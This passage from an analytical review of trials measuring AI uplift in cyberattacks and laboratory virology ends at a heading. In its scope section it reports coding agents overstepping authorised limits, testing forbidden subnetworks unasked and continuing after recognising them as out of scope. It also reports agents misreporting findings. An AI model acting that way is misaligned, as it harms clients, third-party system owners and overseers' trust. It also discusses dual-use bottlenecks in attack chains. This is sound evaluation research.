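Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most on the first questions of the attack chains. They call this onboarding uplift, meaning help that gets a person started. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Execution uplift is help that gets a person through the later, harder steps to completion. For example, a chatbot provides onboarding uplift when it teaches a novice how to look for services on a network, and execution uplift when it helps them adapt a failed attack until it works.

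Meta's results may show the same pattern. The novices' largest apparent gain was in identifying a weakness, the second of the four phases, but that gain wasn't significant either, and practice may explain it. None of them completed the fourth phase. RAND's participants had eight times as long and much better models, but they rarely finished the harder chains.

People in the control arm knew that others had AI, and some may have given up earlier for that reason. Their discouragement would then account for part of the apparent onboarding uplift. A real attacker may be far more motivated than a volunteer and need less encouragement. Aguirre and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

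Execution uplift is also difficult to measure separately, because the people who reach the later steps with AI differ from those who reach them without it. Suppose that each arm has 40 people, ten of whom can program. Without AI, only the programmers get past the first question, and five of them finish. With AI, all 40 get past it, and six programmers and three others finish. Among people who got past the first question, the success rate is 50% without AI and 22.5% with it. AI therefore appears to make the later steps harder, even though more programmers finished with it, as did three people who would not have got past the first question without it.

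Counting all participants gives the correct overall result, nine finishers against five, but combines the two kinds of uplift. Researchers could isolate execution uplift by giving everyone a foothold and randomly assigning AI only for the steps after it.

### Does early help matter if nobody finishes?

A person who answers the first question and then gets stuck has not completed an intrusion, and RAND's results give no strong evidence that 2025 chatbots led to more completed intrusions.

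But a trial can have almost no finishers while AI substantially increases the number of successful attacks in the world. The chance of completing a chain is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the person has reached it:

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k$$

Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the first step from 40% to 80%, and 2% of those who complete it go on to finish, with or without AI. The overall success rate would double, from 0.8% to 1.6%. In a trial with 78 people in each arm, about one person would finish with AI and perhaps none without it. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, 160 would succeed instead of 80.

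This calculation assumes that the people AI helps to start are as capable as those who could start alone. If only 0.2% of these newcomers finish, the 4,000 extra people who get past the first step add only eight successes. How much onboarding uplift matters therefore depends on how newcomers do at the later steps, and a trial with so few finishers provides little evidence about that.

Early help also matters more when the target is easy. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into several devices. These had weak passwords and no second login check, so the attacker didn't need to complete a long chain of difficult steps. The case shows that a low-skilled attacker using AI can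 succeed against poorly protected devices, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the same attacker might have succeeded without AI.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that researchers concentrate on bottlenecks where a little more help could quickly increase successful attacks. Bottlenecks matter under the formula because raising one step's success rate from 5% to 10% doubles the chance of finishing, while raising it from 80% to 85% increases that chance by only about 6%.

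### Do novices gain more than skilled people?

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the novices' larger gains may reflect skill-levelling, where AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Other studies have found this effect, but the team describes its own evidence, which comes mainly from the easiest chain, as limited.

The main rival explanation is a floor effect on the harder chains, which could hide a much larger benefit from AI for one group than for the other. The easiest chain may also have had a ceiling effect for technical participants. If 80% of them could finish it unaided, AI could add at most 20 points, and a gain of 5 points would be a quarter of that.

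A simple model shows how misleading the easiest chain could be. Suppose a person has the same chance $s$ of completing every step, so their chance of finishing $k$ steps is $s^k$. In this invented example, AI improves novices' chances at each step much more than technical people's.

| | Novices alone | Novices with AI | Technical people alone | Technical people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance at each step | 60% | 75% | 85% | 88% |
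| Finish a 3-step chain | 22% | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Finish a 20-step chain | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 8% |

On the short chain, novices gain about 21 percentage points and technical people gain 7, which resembles RAND's result. On the long chain, novices gain almost nothing and technical people gain 4 points. With 39 people in each group, one or two technical people would finish the long chain without AI and about three would finish with it, while probably no novices would finish either way. Researchers would see a floor effect and could easily miss that AI had doubled the technical group's success rate.

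So AI can narrow the gap between novices and skilled attackers on short tasks and widen it on long ones. The long tasks matter more in assessing the danger to a well-defended target, and on those the skilled attacker with AI may be the greater concern.

Evidence from a live hacking competition also suggests that AI doesn't simply close the gap between novices and experts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes how teams used an AI assistant under time pressure. Many had planned to work alongside it but ended up handing over whole tasks. Experts gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results, while novices often wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks. Some less skilled participants repeated their requests, hoping for a better answer. Yu and colleagues cite a study of software reverse engineering in which the benefit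 of AI also varied with expertise, and unreliable answers could cancel out that benefit.

But the competition also had participants with little or no experience who used the AI to learn. This is close to what RAND means by onboarding, and it may explain why novices can gain a lot on the first questions but still fail later. A beginner can ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar tool without knowing much, but getting useful help with a failed attack is harder because they have to recognise and report the details that matter.

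An agent removes much of that difficulty because it runs the commands and reads the errors itself. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to a coding agent with models available in April 2026, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. RAND's estimates therefore apply to people using 2025 chatbots. If researchers repeated the trial with agents, novices might well show the larger uplift even on the hardest chain, because the agent could enable both groups to complete it and novices would start from a lower unaided success rate.

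## Penetration testers working with a coding agent

RAND's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, but few penetration testers now seem to work that way. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used AI for it in the previous twelve months. Of these users, 54% relied mainly on general coding agents, 37% on specialised or customised agents, and 9% on a chatbot.

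The respondents were volunteers from security communities and personal networks, and 96% of answers came from internet addresses in mainland China, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports a similar pattern in research by CREST, an industry body for security testing. Among firms that offer threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attackers' methods, 81% use AI beyond the experimental stage, though they give it limited autonomy.

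Yu and colleagues published a trial alongside their November 2026 survey. It measured how much a coding agent helps penetration testers and, unlike Meta's and RAND's chatbot studies, found a large and statistically significant uplift.

### The testers, the network and the agent

None of the 40 participants was a novice, so the results apply to people who could already carry out a penetration test. Yu and colleagues used CVs and project records to sort the participants into four categories of experience before pairing them. Each arm had three people with extensive real-world experience, ten with a sustained record of independent testing, six with established hands-on experience and one who had done practical projects.

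The practice network had an outer zone and, behind it, three internal zones for office computers, operations and core systems. Participants received one starting address and a statement of what they could test. They had to find the machines and their weaknesses themselves.

The AI arm used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of an Anthropic model. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) had released the model in September and promoted it as a way to cut the cost of running agents. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it rarely interrupted authorised testing on safety grounds. The trial therefore comes closer than RAND's to measuring what an attacker would gain from a model that seldom refuses.

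The control arm could not use any language model. If the participants had the same habits as the survey respondents, most of them normally tested with AI, and some may have been out of practice without it. The trial could then overstate the advantage of AI users over testers who had never relied on AI.

The model might also have had an unfair advantage if its training data had included details of the practice network. To check, the researchers asked the model six questions about details they had withheld from participants, and it got none of them right.

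### Points for findings

Participants wrote reports on the weaknesses they had found. People sometimes split one weakness across several entries or combine several in one entry, so the researchers first divided the reports into separate findings. They treated two claims by the same person as duplicates if both involved the same machine, weak point and result.

They then checked each claim against the recorded evidence and accepted it only if the participant had demonstrated a result that mattered in its own right. For example, a participant who had already gained access to a database got no further credit for exporting more data from it.

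| Severity | Points | What the tester demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | Complete control of a target or its main function |
| High | 5 | Substantial unauthorised access, or exposure of sensitive information |
| Medium | 3 | A real effect, but with limited reach or privileges |
| Low | 2 | A minor weakness or limited exposure |
| Informational | 1 | Security information with no demonstrated attack |

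The participants and the agent-only run together produced 128 distinct findings. Two experts separately rated the severity of each and agreed on 115. A third expert reviewed the other 13, and the three settled these by discussion and majority vote.

The experts rated a single shared list, so a weakness earned the same points no matter who found it. The earlier decision to accept or reject a claim was more open to bias, because the evidence from the AI arm included the agent's logs and the reviewers could probably tell which arm a claim came from.

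The scoring also rewards quantity. Eight informational findings earn as many points as complete control of a machine, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean a tester got far into the network.

### Scores and access

| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median number of findings | 14 | 2 |
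| Mean number of high or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Mean number of targets with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. Yu and colleagues assessed this with a sign test, which uses only the winner of each pair. If AI made no difference, random assignment would make each pair a fair coin toss. The chance that either side would win at least 18 of 20 tosses is

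$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = 2 \times \frac{190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0004$$

The p-value stays below 0.001 even after a correction for testing both scores and findings. A few exceptional scores can't produce this result, because a win by one point counts the same as a win by a hundred. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how large the uplift is.

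The AI arm's mean score is about 2.5 times the control arm's, but its median is more than four times the control arm's. Much of the difference between these ratios comes from one unassisted tester, who scored 158 points, the highest score in the trial and 30% of the control arm's total. No one with AI scored above 135, so this tester's pair was one of the two in which the AI user did not score higher.

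The AI users reported more than twice as many high and critical findings as the control arm, and these findings account for 78% of the gap in mean scores. However, they made up a smaller share of the AI users' total findings (61%, against 73% in the control arm).

For an attacker, access to the internal network would usually matter more than points. The agent-only run scored 76, above the AI arm's mean, but had no findings on internal machines. Among the testers, 65% of those with AI had such a finding, compared with 15% of those without, an uplift of 50 percentage points. If we treat the arms as two separate groups, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 20 to 70 points, and even the low end would be a substantial effect.

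This uplift came later in the intrusion than the help that RAND's novices got from chatbots. All 40 testers gained a foothold in the outer zone, so AI could not increase the number who got that far. The groups differed in how many people then reached the internal network, which is fairly strong evidence of execution uplift. Because nobody dropped out at the first step, the randomised groups were still intact when they went on to the later steps. However, AI users may have gained their first foothold sooner and had more time left, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to help with the later steps.

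Testers who got inside had findings on about eight targets each, whether they had AI (7.8) or not (8.0). AI may still have helped at this stage, because the three unassisted testers who got in were probably among the strongest in their arm, while the thirteen with AI must have included some who would have failed alone. If so, AI helped weaker testers cover about as much of the network as strong unassisted ones.

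### How people steered the agent

All 20 AI users began by giving the agent the whole task, with its goals and scope, and then kept intervening. Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 interventions in the logs and screen recordings, with a median of 44 per person, or about one every eleven minutes. Two experts classified each intervention by what the person was doing and whether the agent then changed its line of attack. An intervention could belong to more than one type.

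| Type of intervention | Number | Agent then changed or widened its line of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: choosing a target, method or next step | 544 | 45% |
| Constraining: setting limits or stopping an action | 243 | 46% |
| Informing: supplying facts or results | 196 | 26% |
| Approving: allowing a proposed action | 193 | 16% |
| Checking: asking for an explanation or proof | 146 | 18% |
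| Correcting: pointing out an error | 40 | 20% |

Steering made up 48% of interventions. Even when the agent paused for an answer, people steered it about twice as often as they approved what it proposed. They used constraints mostly on their own initiative, for instance to stop an attempt that was taking too long.

In the live hacking contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, by contrast, many teams ended up handing whole tasks to the AI. More than half of the participants had little or no expertise in such contests. The testers in this trial knew the work much better and may have been better able to judge which of the agent's suggestions to pursue.

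Two sessions show how much could depend on that judgement. In one, the agent reported that it had exhausted the routes it had tried without gaining control of the machine. The tester told it to keep investigating, and later to search more broadly. The agent then gained another foothold and got into the internal network. In the other, the agent had a foothold but couldn't get deeper, and reported that no workable opportunities remained. The tester accepted this and stopped trying to go further.

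Sixteen people got into identical copies of the internal network, so there was a way in. The second tester might have succeeded by continuing, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many others rejected a similar verdict and still failed to get in. An attacker without the experience to doubt an agent's pessimistic verdict may give up on a vulnerable network.

Other interventions saved time. When the agent stalled on one web application, a tester pointed it to another, which led to the internal network. Another tester asked why an attack was taking longer than it should, and the agent found the fault, adjusted its approach and eventually gained full control of an internal machine. Agents also helped testers, as when one spotted that its user had misread information about the network's routing.

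Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Scores also rose with the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processed, but less closely (0.54). Two testers each used roughly 500 million input and output tokens, but one intervened 83 times and scored 135, while the other intervened 14 times and scored 12.

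These results don't show that more intervention causes better results. Success may itself lead to more intervention, since a tester who gets inside has more machines to choose between, and one with many findings has more to discuss when writing them up. Nearly a fifth of all interventions concerned reports. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, although that session used about three times as many tokens as the one that scored 135.

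### Twelve testers through the same door

Of the 13 AI users who reached internal machines, 12 first got in through the same web application. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside went through the network's gateway, but no AI user got in that way. Only one AI user had the agent try the gateway, and had to tell it explicitly to do so. When that failed, the agent got in through the same web application as the others.

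The model's tendencies probably explain much of this convergence, since every AI user was directing the same model. But the application may also have been the easiest entry point, in which case many people using a different model would have found it too.

As a group, the AI arm still made more distinct findings than the control arm, 104 compared with 62. Both arms found 46 of the same weaknesses. The 16 that only unassisted testers found included ten rated high-severity and one rated critical. A company that hired only testers assisted by this model could therefore have missed some serious problems, even though each tester would probably have reported more.

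Because testers converged on one vulnerable application, the uplift in internal access also depends heavily on that weakness. If the application had been secure, some of the twelve would have found another way in, but perhaps not many in eight hours. AI might then have given the testers far less of an advantage, or none. The uplift could also have been larger on a network whose weakest point suited the model even better.

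### Actions outside the scope

Fifteen of the 20 AI users also overreached at least once, compared with two of the 20 unassisted testers. Yu and colleagues compared the pairs with McNemar's test, which counts only pairs in which exactly one member overreached. Their p-value of 0.00098 corresponds to 14 pairs in which only the AI user overreached and one in which only the unassisted tester did.

The researchers counted 505 out-of-scope actions in the AI arm and 8 in the control arm. Four people, with 85 to 133 actions each, accounted for 87% of the AI arm's total. Excluding these four and their partners, 11 of 16 AI users and 2 of 16 unassisted testers still overreached. The number of people who overreached is therefore a better guide than the number of actions.

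The totals are also hard to interpret because an agent can issue many more commands in eight hours than a person can. It would be fairer to compare the share of each arm's actions that were out of scope, but Yu and colleagues don't report it. They also count a scan of a whole forbidden subnetwork as a single action, however many machines it touches, so the figures don't measure potential damage.

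More AI users got into the internal network, where they could come across neighbouring systems that were off limits, and this might explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the agent-only run made 73 out-of-scope actions without getting inside.

The logs show several ways that testing went out of scope. One tester asked the agent to check the connection to two permitted subnetworks. The agent found another, out-of-scope subnetwork and tested it without asking. In a different session, the agent offered a forbidden network as one of several options and the tester picked it. The agent later recognised that the network was not in the original scope but carried on, treating the tester's choice as permission. In a third session, the agent refused to test forbidden networks, but out-of-scope actions still occurred later.

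Agents also overreach when no person is steering them. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 web-security tasks whose goals they could reach only by breaking the stated scope. Depending on the model, agents stayed within scope in 34% to 87% of attempts. These results probably overstate how often agents break scope in ordinary testing, where there is often a permitted route to the goal. An audit also found that the automated judge wrongly flagged some harmless attempts.

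Models that were better at hacking were sometimes also better at respecting limits. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks when no scope applied, and stayed within scope in 70% of attempts when one did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71% and stayed within scope in only 34%. Caldwell and colleagues did not test the DeepSeek model that Yu and colleagues used, but such large differences suggest that another model could have overreached much more or much less in the trial. Stating the scope in formal language made no consistent difference.

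The survey offers some support for the trial's result. Respondents chose up to two problems they encountered most often with AI. Among the 60 who usually gave an agent a goal and let it plan the steps, 43% chose departures from the scope or from safety limits. Among people who worked with AI in more limited ways, the figure was between 6% and 26%. Everyone in the trial's AI arm began by delegating the whole goal, so these answers would suggest a high rate of overreach in that arm.

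Even if AI could do all the technical work by itself, 85% of respondents said they would still keep a person involved, most often to control risks and enforce limits. Some of them do this work for a living and may have been defending their jobs. But the trial shows that their concern about scope is reasonable, and that having a person present doesn't resolve it.

Overreach can be serious for a company that commissions a penetration test, because the agent may disrupt systems that belong to somebody else. Caldwell and colleagues point out that a tester whose agent strays onto such a system may have committed a crime. A real attacker has no authorised scope to exceed, so the only drawback of straying is perhaps a greater risk of being noticed. Overreach is therefore a drawback of using AI in legitimate testing, but not a reason to lower the estimate of what AI adds to an attack.

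### Three times as many claims to check

The AI arm's reports contained 411 candidate findings, and the control arm's contained 139. Reviewers rejected 25.5% of the AI arm's candidates, and the control arm's totals imply that they rejected about 19% of its candidates. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The main drawback was the volume of material to review. Reviewers had to examine nearly three times as many claims from the AI arm as from the control arm, and they rejected about 105 from the AI arm and 27 from the control arm. The AI users' sessions left 2,250 files, and the evidence for a single finding was often scattered across several of them. The model cost only about 5% of what the participants were paid. Yu and colleagues don't estimate the cost of the expert reviewers' time, which could easily have been higher than the model's.

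Everyone in the AI arm used the agent to prepare reports, which introduced some errors. One report described a suspected weakness in a password-reset function as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another attributed stolen login details to the wrong machine. Agents also left out results from earlier in a session, which two testers recovered by asking the agent to check its records.

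Many of these reporting errors would not matter in a real intrusion, because an attacker doesn't have to convince a reviewer. But an attacker who is wrong about which accounts or machines they control could still waste time. The scoring excluded unsupported claims, so they don't account for the uplift in findings.

### One network and one model

The small p-values account for differences between people but not between networks. Repeating the trial with another 200 testers on the same network would give a more precise estimate of the uplift there, but it would not show whether the agent helps on a network with other weaknesses. Researchers would need to test several networks to find out, because results can depend on what a particular network contains, as with the twelve testers who entered through one application.

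The choice of model is another limit. Yu and colleagues selected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly for its performance on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026)*, DeepSeek's technical report, the model scored 88.1% on CyberGym, compared with 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored well below Sol on two other security benchmarks, with 15.3% against 33.7% on ExploitGym and 62.8% against 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro. Treating the trial as a test of the best AI available in autumn 2026 would therefore be misleading.

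Such models may be particularly weak at long intrusions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested an earlier DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. On short tasks, it was about level with a leading closed model released five months before it. On a simulated company network, it did worse than a weaker closed model seven months older. V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on all three security benchmarks, but these don't show whether it has the same difficulty with long attacks. A stronger agent might have helped more of the 20 testers get inside, or left them with less to contribute.

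The trial is also too small to show whether AI helps weaker attackers more than stronger ones. Each arm had three people in the highest experience category and only one in the lowest. The best score came from someone without AI, which shows that an exceptional tester could beat every AI user in the trial, but not how that person would have scored with the agent.

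## Novices carrying out laboratory work with AI

The testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues could hand whole stretches of an intrusion to an agent. A novice at a laboratory bench in 2025 could get only advice from AI, and still had to measure the liquids, look after the cells and notice when something had gone wrong. The strongest evidence on how much such advice helps comes from a trial reported by Hong and colleagues and run by Active Site, an American research nonprofit, in the summer of 2025. Only about one participant in seventeen completed the main sequence of tasks. Access to chatbots didn't visibly increase that proportion, although participants who had it tended to get further through the sequence.

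### Eight weeks without instructions

The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August. The 153 novices worked alone, over 39 sessions of four hours each, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence:

- micropipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and multiplying
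- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, with a type of virus that doesn't cause disease
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a particular genetic molecule a sample contains

The core sequence was cell culture, cloning and virus production. The main outcome was the share of people in each arm who completed all three.

Participants could work on several tasks at once and try each as often as they liked, but they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. They did not use the product of one task in the next. Completing the core sequence therefore showed that a person had the separate skills, but not that they could run the whole workflow as one project.

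Participants received a required result for each task but no instructions, so they had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items and work out how to use the equipment. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The rules also barred them from studying the tasks at home.

The AI arm had the same internet access as the control arm, plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the end of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before random assignment.

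Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and only two coordinators knew who was in which arm. The researchers registered the design before participants began work, and the detailed analysis plan before learning who had used AI. They changed some rules later. For example, after the sessions ended, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original target, because they had supplied too little material for that target to be realistic. They still didn't know which samples came from which arm, so they could not have used the change to favor either one.

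### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts for predictions, and the result surprised most of them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

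The AI arm did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
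| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The AI arm did better on most tasks but had fewer finishers. Anyone who produced virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so the finishers were the people who managed both virus production and cloning. In the control arm, five of the nine people who produced virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with four of the 14 in the AI arm. The AI arm clearly lost its advantage at cloning, though with so few people, chance could easily account for this.

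The AI arm led by 13.6 percentage points in cell culture and was slightly behind in cloning, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When they planned the trial, they assumed that AI would raise success at cloning from 58.5% to 85.5%, and success at cell culture only from 53% to 58%. Cloning seems well suited to a chatbot because much of it is reading sequences and choosing the right pieces, whereas cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

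The cell culture result is the trial's best evidence of uplift, but it isn't strong evidence. It is close to significant, and becomes significant if the analysis includes only people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early. In that group, 51 of 64 people succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (p = 0.025). But excluding people after random assignment can make the arms less comparable, since those who quit may have been the ones who were struggling. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 19%.

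If the effect is real, it is fairly large. Access to AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8, close to the factor of about 1.9 for a score one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning. The researchers found no sign that AI helped people with high scores more or less than others, but testing for such a difference would need a much larger trial.

### What the pooled estimate means

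Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five in one statistical model. They did this after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it is less protected against hopeful choices than the analysis they had registered. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_j x_i + u_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that participant $i$ succeeds at task $j$, $a_j$ reflects how easy the task is, and $u_i$ reflects how skilled the participant is. The variable $x_i$ is 1 for participants with AI and 0 for everyone else. The effect of AI, $b_j$, can differ between tasks, but the model treats the five effects as related. It therefore pulls an unusual estimate towards the others, especially when few people succeeded at that task.

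For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are sound, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that interval. A 95% confidence interval doesn't allow that statement, because its 95% is how often the method would capture the true value in repeated trials, not the chance that any one interval contains it.

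The interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Under the model, the estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. If 20% of novices would succeed at such a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it.

The model also gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people in the AI arm finished it. The estimate is above 1 because the model draws on results from the tasks where AI seemed to help, including micropipetting. This is reasonable if AI helps similarly with all laboratory work, but harder to justify if chatbots are good at explaining cell culture and bad at cloning, because a person needs both skills to finish. The other models the researchers tried gave similar pooled estimates but different ones for individual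 tasks.

### How far people got

The AI arm also finished cell culture sooner. Half of its members had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 in the control arm. If people who never succeeded are counted as taking the full 53 days, the average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a difference of six days (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). Part of this gap is due to more people in the AI arm succeeding at all, so AI wouldn't necessarily have saved a given person six days. Speed did not differ significantly on the other core tasks.

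Hong and colleagues also monitored 22 steps across the four tasks after micropipetting. A larger share of the AI arm reached each step except the last one in cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 17 steps and reports that the AI arm was ahead at 16.

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four. If each step were a separate coin toss, a given arm would lead at 21 or more with a probability of about 1 in 180,000. But suppose 60 people in one arm and 50 in the other start a task, and half of those remaining in each arm drop out at each step. The first arm will lead at every step, though the arms differ only in how many people started.

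A better measure is how far each person got in each task. Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further, which is moderate evidence of a benefit. Results on the preregistered intermediate goals were similar. The AI arm was ahead on three of the four and tied on virus production, where ten people in each arm reached the goal.

Results on these intermediate goals also suggest that AI helped mainly in the early stages. In cell culture, participants first had to keep cells healthy through one round of growth, which 58 people with AI and 49 without managed to do. The AI arm led by 10.9 points at that stage and by 13.6 at the end. In cloning, 22 people with AI and 18 without produced at least one nearly correct piece of DNA, but only 12 of the 22 went on to complete the task, compared with 14 of the 18. The pattern was much the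 same in RAND's trial of intrusions, where uplift was clearer in onboarding than in execution.

### No uplift, or help that stopped short

The outcome that the researchers chose in advance showed no gain, but the AI arm was ahead on almost every other measure. One interpretation is that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices no practical uplift, since the chosen outcome didn't improve and someone who needs all three skills to make a virus can't do it with two. Anyone who takes this view still has to explain the AI arm's lead on the other measures.

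Chance could explain much of it, since an early lead can carry through many steps. The arms also differed a little at the start. Twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm, although the two arms had similar laboratory experience. Participants also knew which arm they were in, and those with AI may have started more tasks simply because they felt better equipped. Each of these explanations is plausible, but if AI didn't help at all, it would probably take several of them together to explain the results.

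The alternative is that AI gave participants real help without getting them to completion. Chance is a good explanation for why fewer people then finished with AI than without it. If AI raised the true completion rate from 6.6% to 8.7%, in line with the model's ratio of 1.32, a trial of this size would still have fewer finishers in the AI arm about a quarter of the time. This would happen about 6% of the time if AI doubled the rate, and less than 1% of the time if it tripled the rate. The result is therefore weak evidence against modest help and fairly strong evidence against a tripling.

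The time limit may have hidden some of the benefit. A person in the control arm who succeeded at cell culture on day 45 had only eight days left for virus production, while someone in the AI arm who succeeded on day 31 had 22 days. More people in the AI arm went on to produce virus. In a longer trial, this advantage might have grown, or the control arm might have caught up.

Lack of time is less likely to have been the only problem in cloning, which participants could start early in the trial. The AI arm started requesting materials sooner, but the two arms requested the correct ones at similar rates. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave participants wrong advice. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, a better model would have helped more than extra weeks.

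The case that AI gives novices real but incomplete help seems somewhat stronger, mainly because of the cell culture results. For the core sequence, the data hardly distinguish between the two views. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR that the trial is still informative because it established how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial found an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, that baseline would make the result much easier to interpret.

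Righetti also warns that trials like this could understate what AI can do for a real attacker. They measure a model's ability together with the participant's ability to use it, and other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But Active Site gave both arms a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build.

### The Los Alamos pilot

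In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe a much smaller study. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The three-day task was to modify bacteria to produce a particular protein, and it ended with a chemical analysis to confirm that the protein was there.

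On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. Most of the failures came on the second day. Everyone who had failed could try once more, and after two attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed all three days. The analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

If AI made no difference, a gap in the AI arm's favour as large as the one on the first attempt would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. With one success in the control arm, all five people in the AI arm would have had to succeed for the result to be significant. The researchers call the study a pilot and say it had too few participants to establish uplift.

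The comparison also has a flaw that more participants wouldn't fix. An expert offered help to anyone who got stuck in either arm, for example with writing another prompt. This let the researchers observe more of the task, but it gave the control arm some of the support that a chatbot is supposed to provide. Without an expert in the room, the gap between the arms could have been larger, or it could have been smaller if the experts' help with prompts made the AI more useful than it would have been to a novice working alone.

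The researchers' observations are more useful than the scores. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with camera input and a voice, expecting novices to prefer it to text. Participants found it distracting. Some disliked its voice or frequent questions, and others had trouble pointing the camera at their work. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, which worked in text, but participants then complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

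A wrong answer about a machine can stop a novice at the bench who has no way of knowing whether the mistake is theirs, whereas in a knowledge test it may lose only one mark. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) says of the pilot that a confident error can waste hours and encourage unsafe improvisation. Correct instructions can also fail if the novice can't translate them into the right setting on the right device.

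The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, to avoid a ceiling effect. Its own task was too easy by this standard, although the experts' help makes it hard to tell by how much. The team also recommends dividing the task into independent segments, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next.

Active Site's results show that the advice about difficulty can be taken too far. A very hard task works well only if AI makes success common, and in Active Site's core sequence it didn't, which produced a strong floor effect. Independent segments would reduce this problem. Participants could work on cloning even if their cells kept dying, but they had to complete cell culture before starting virus production, so many never got to attempt virus production.

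### AISI's laboratory studies

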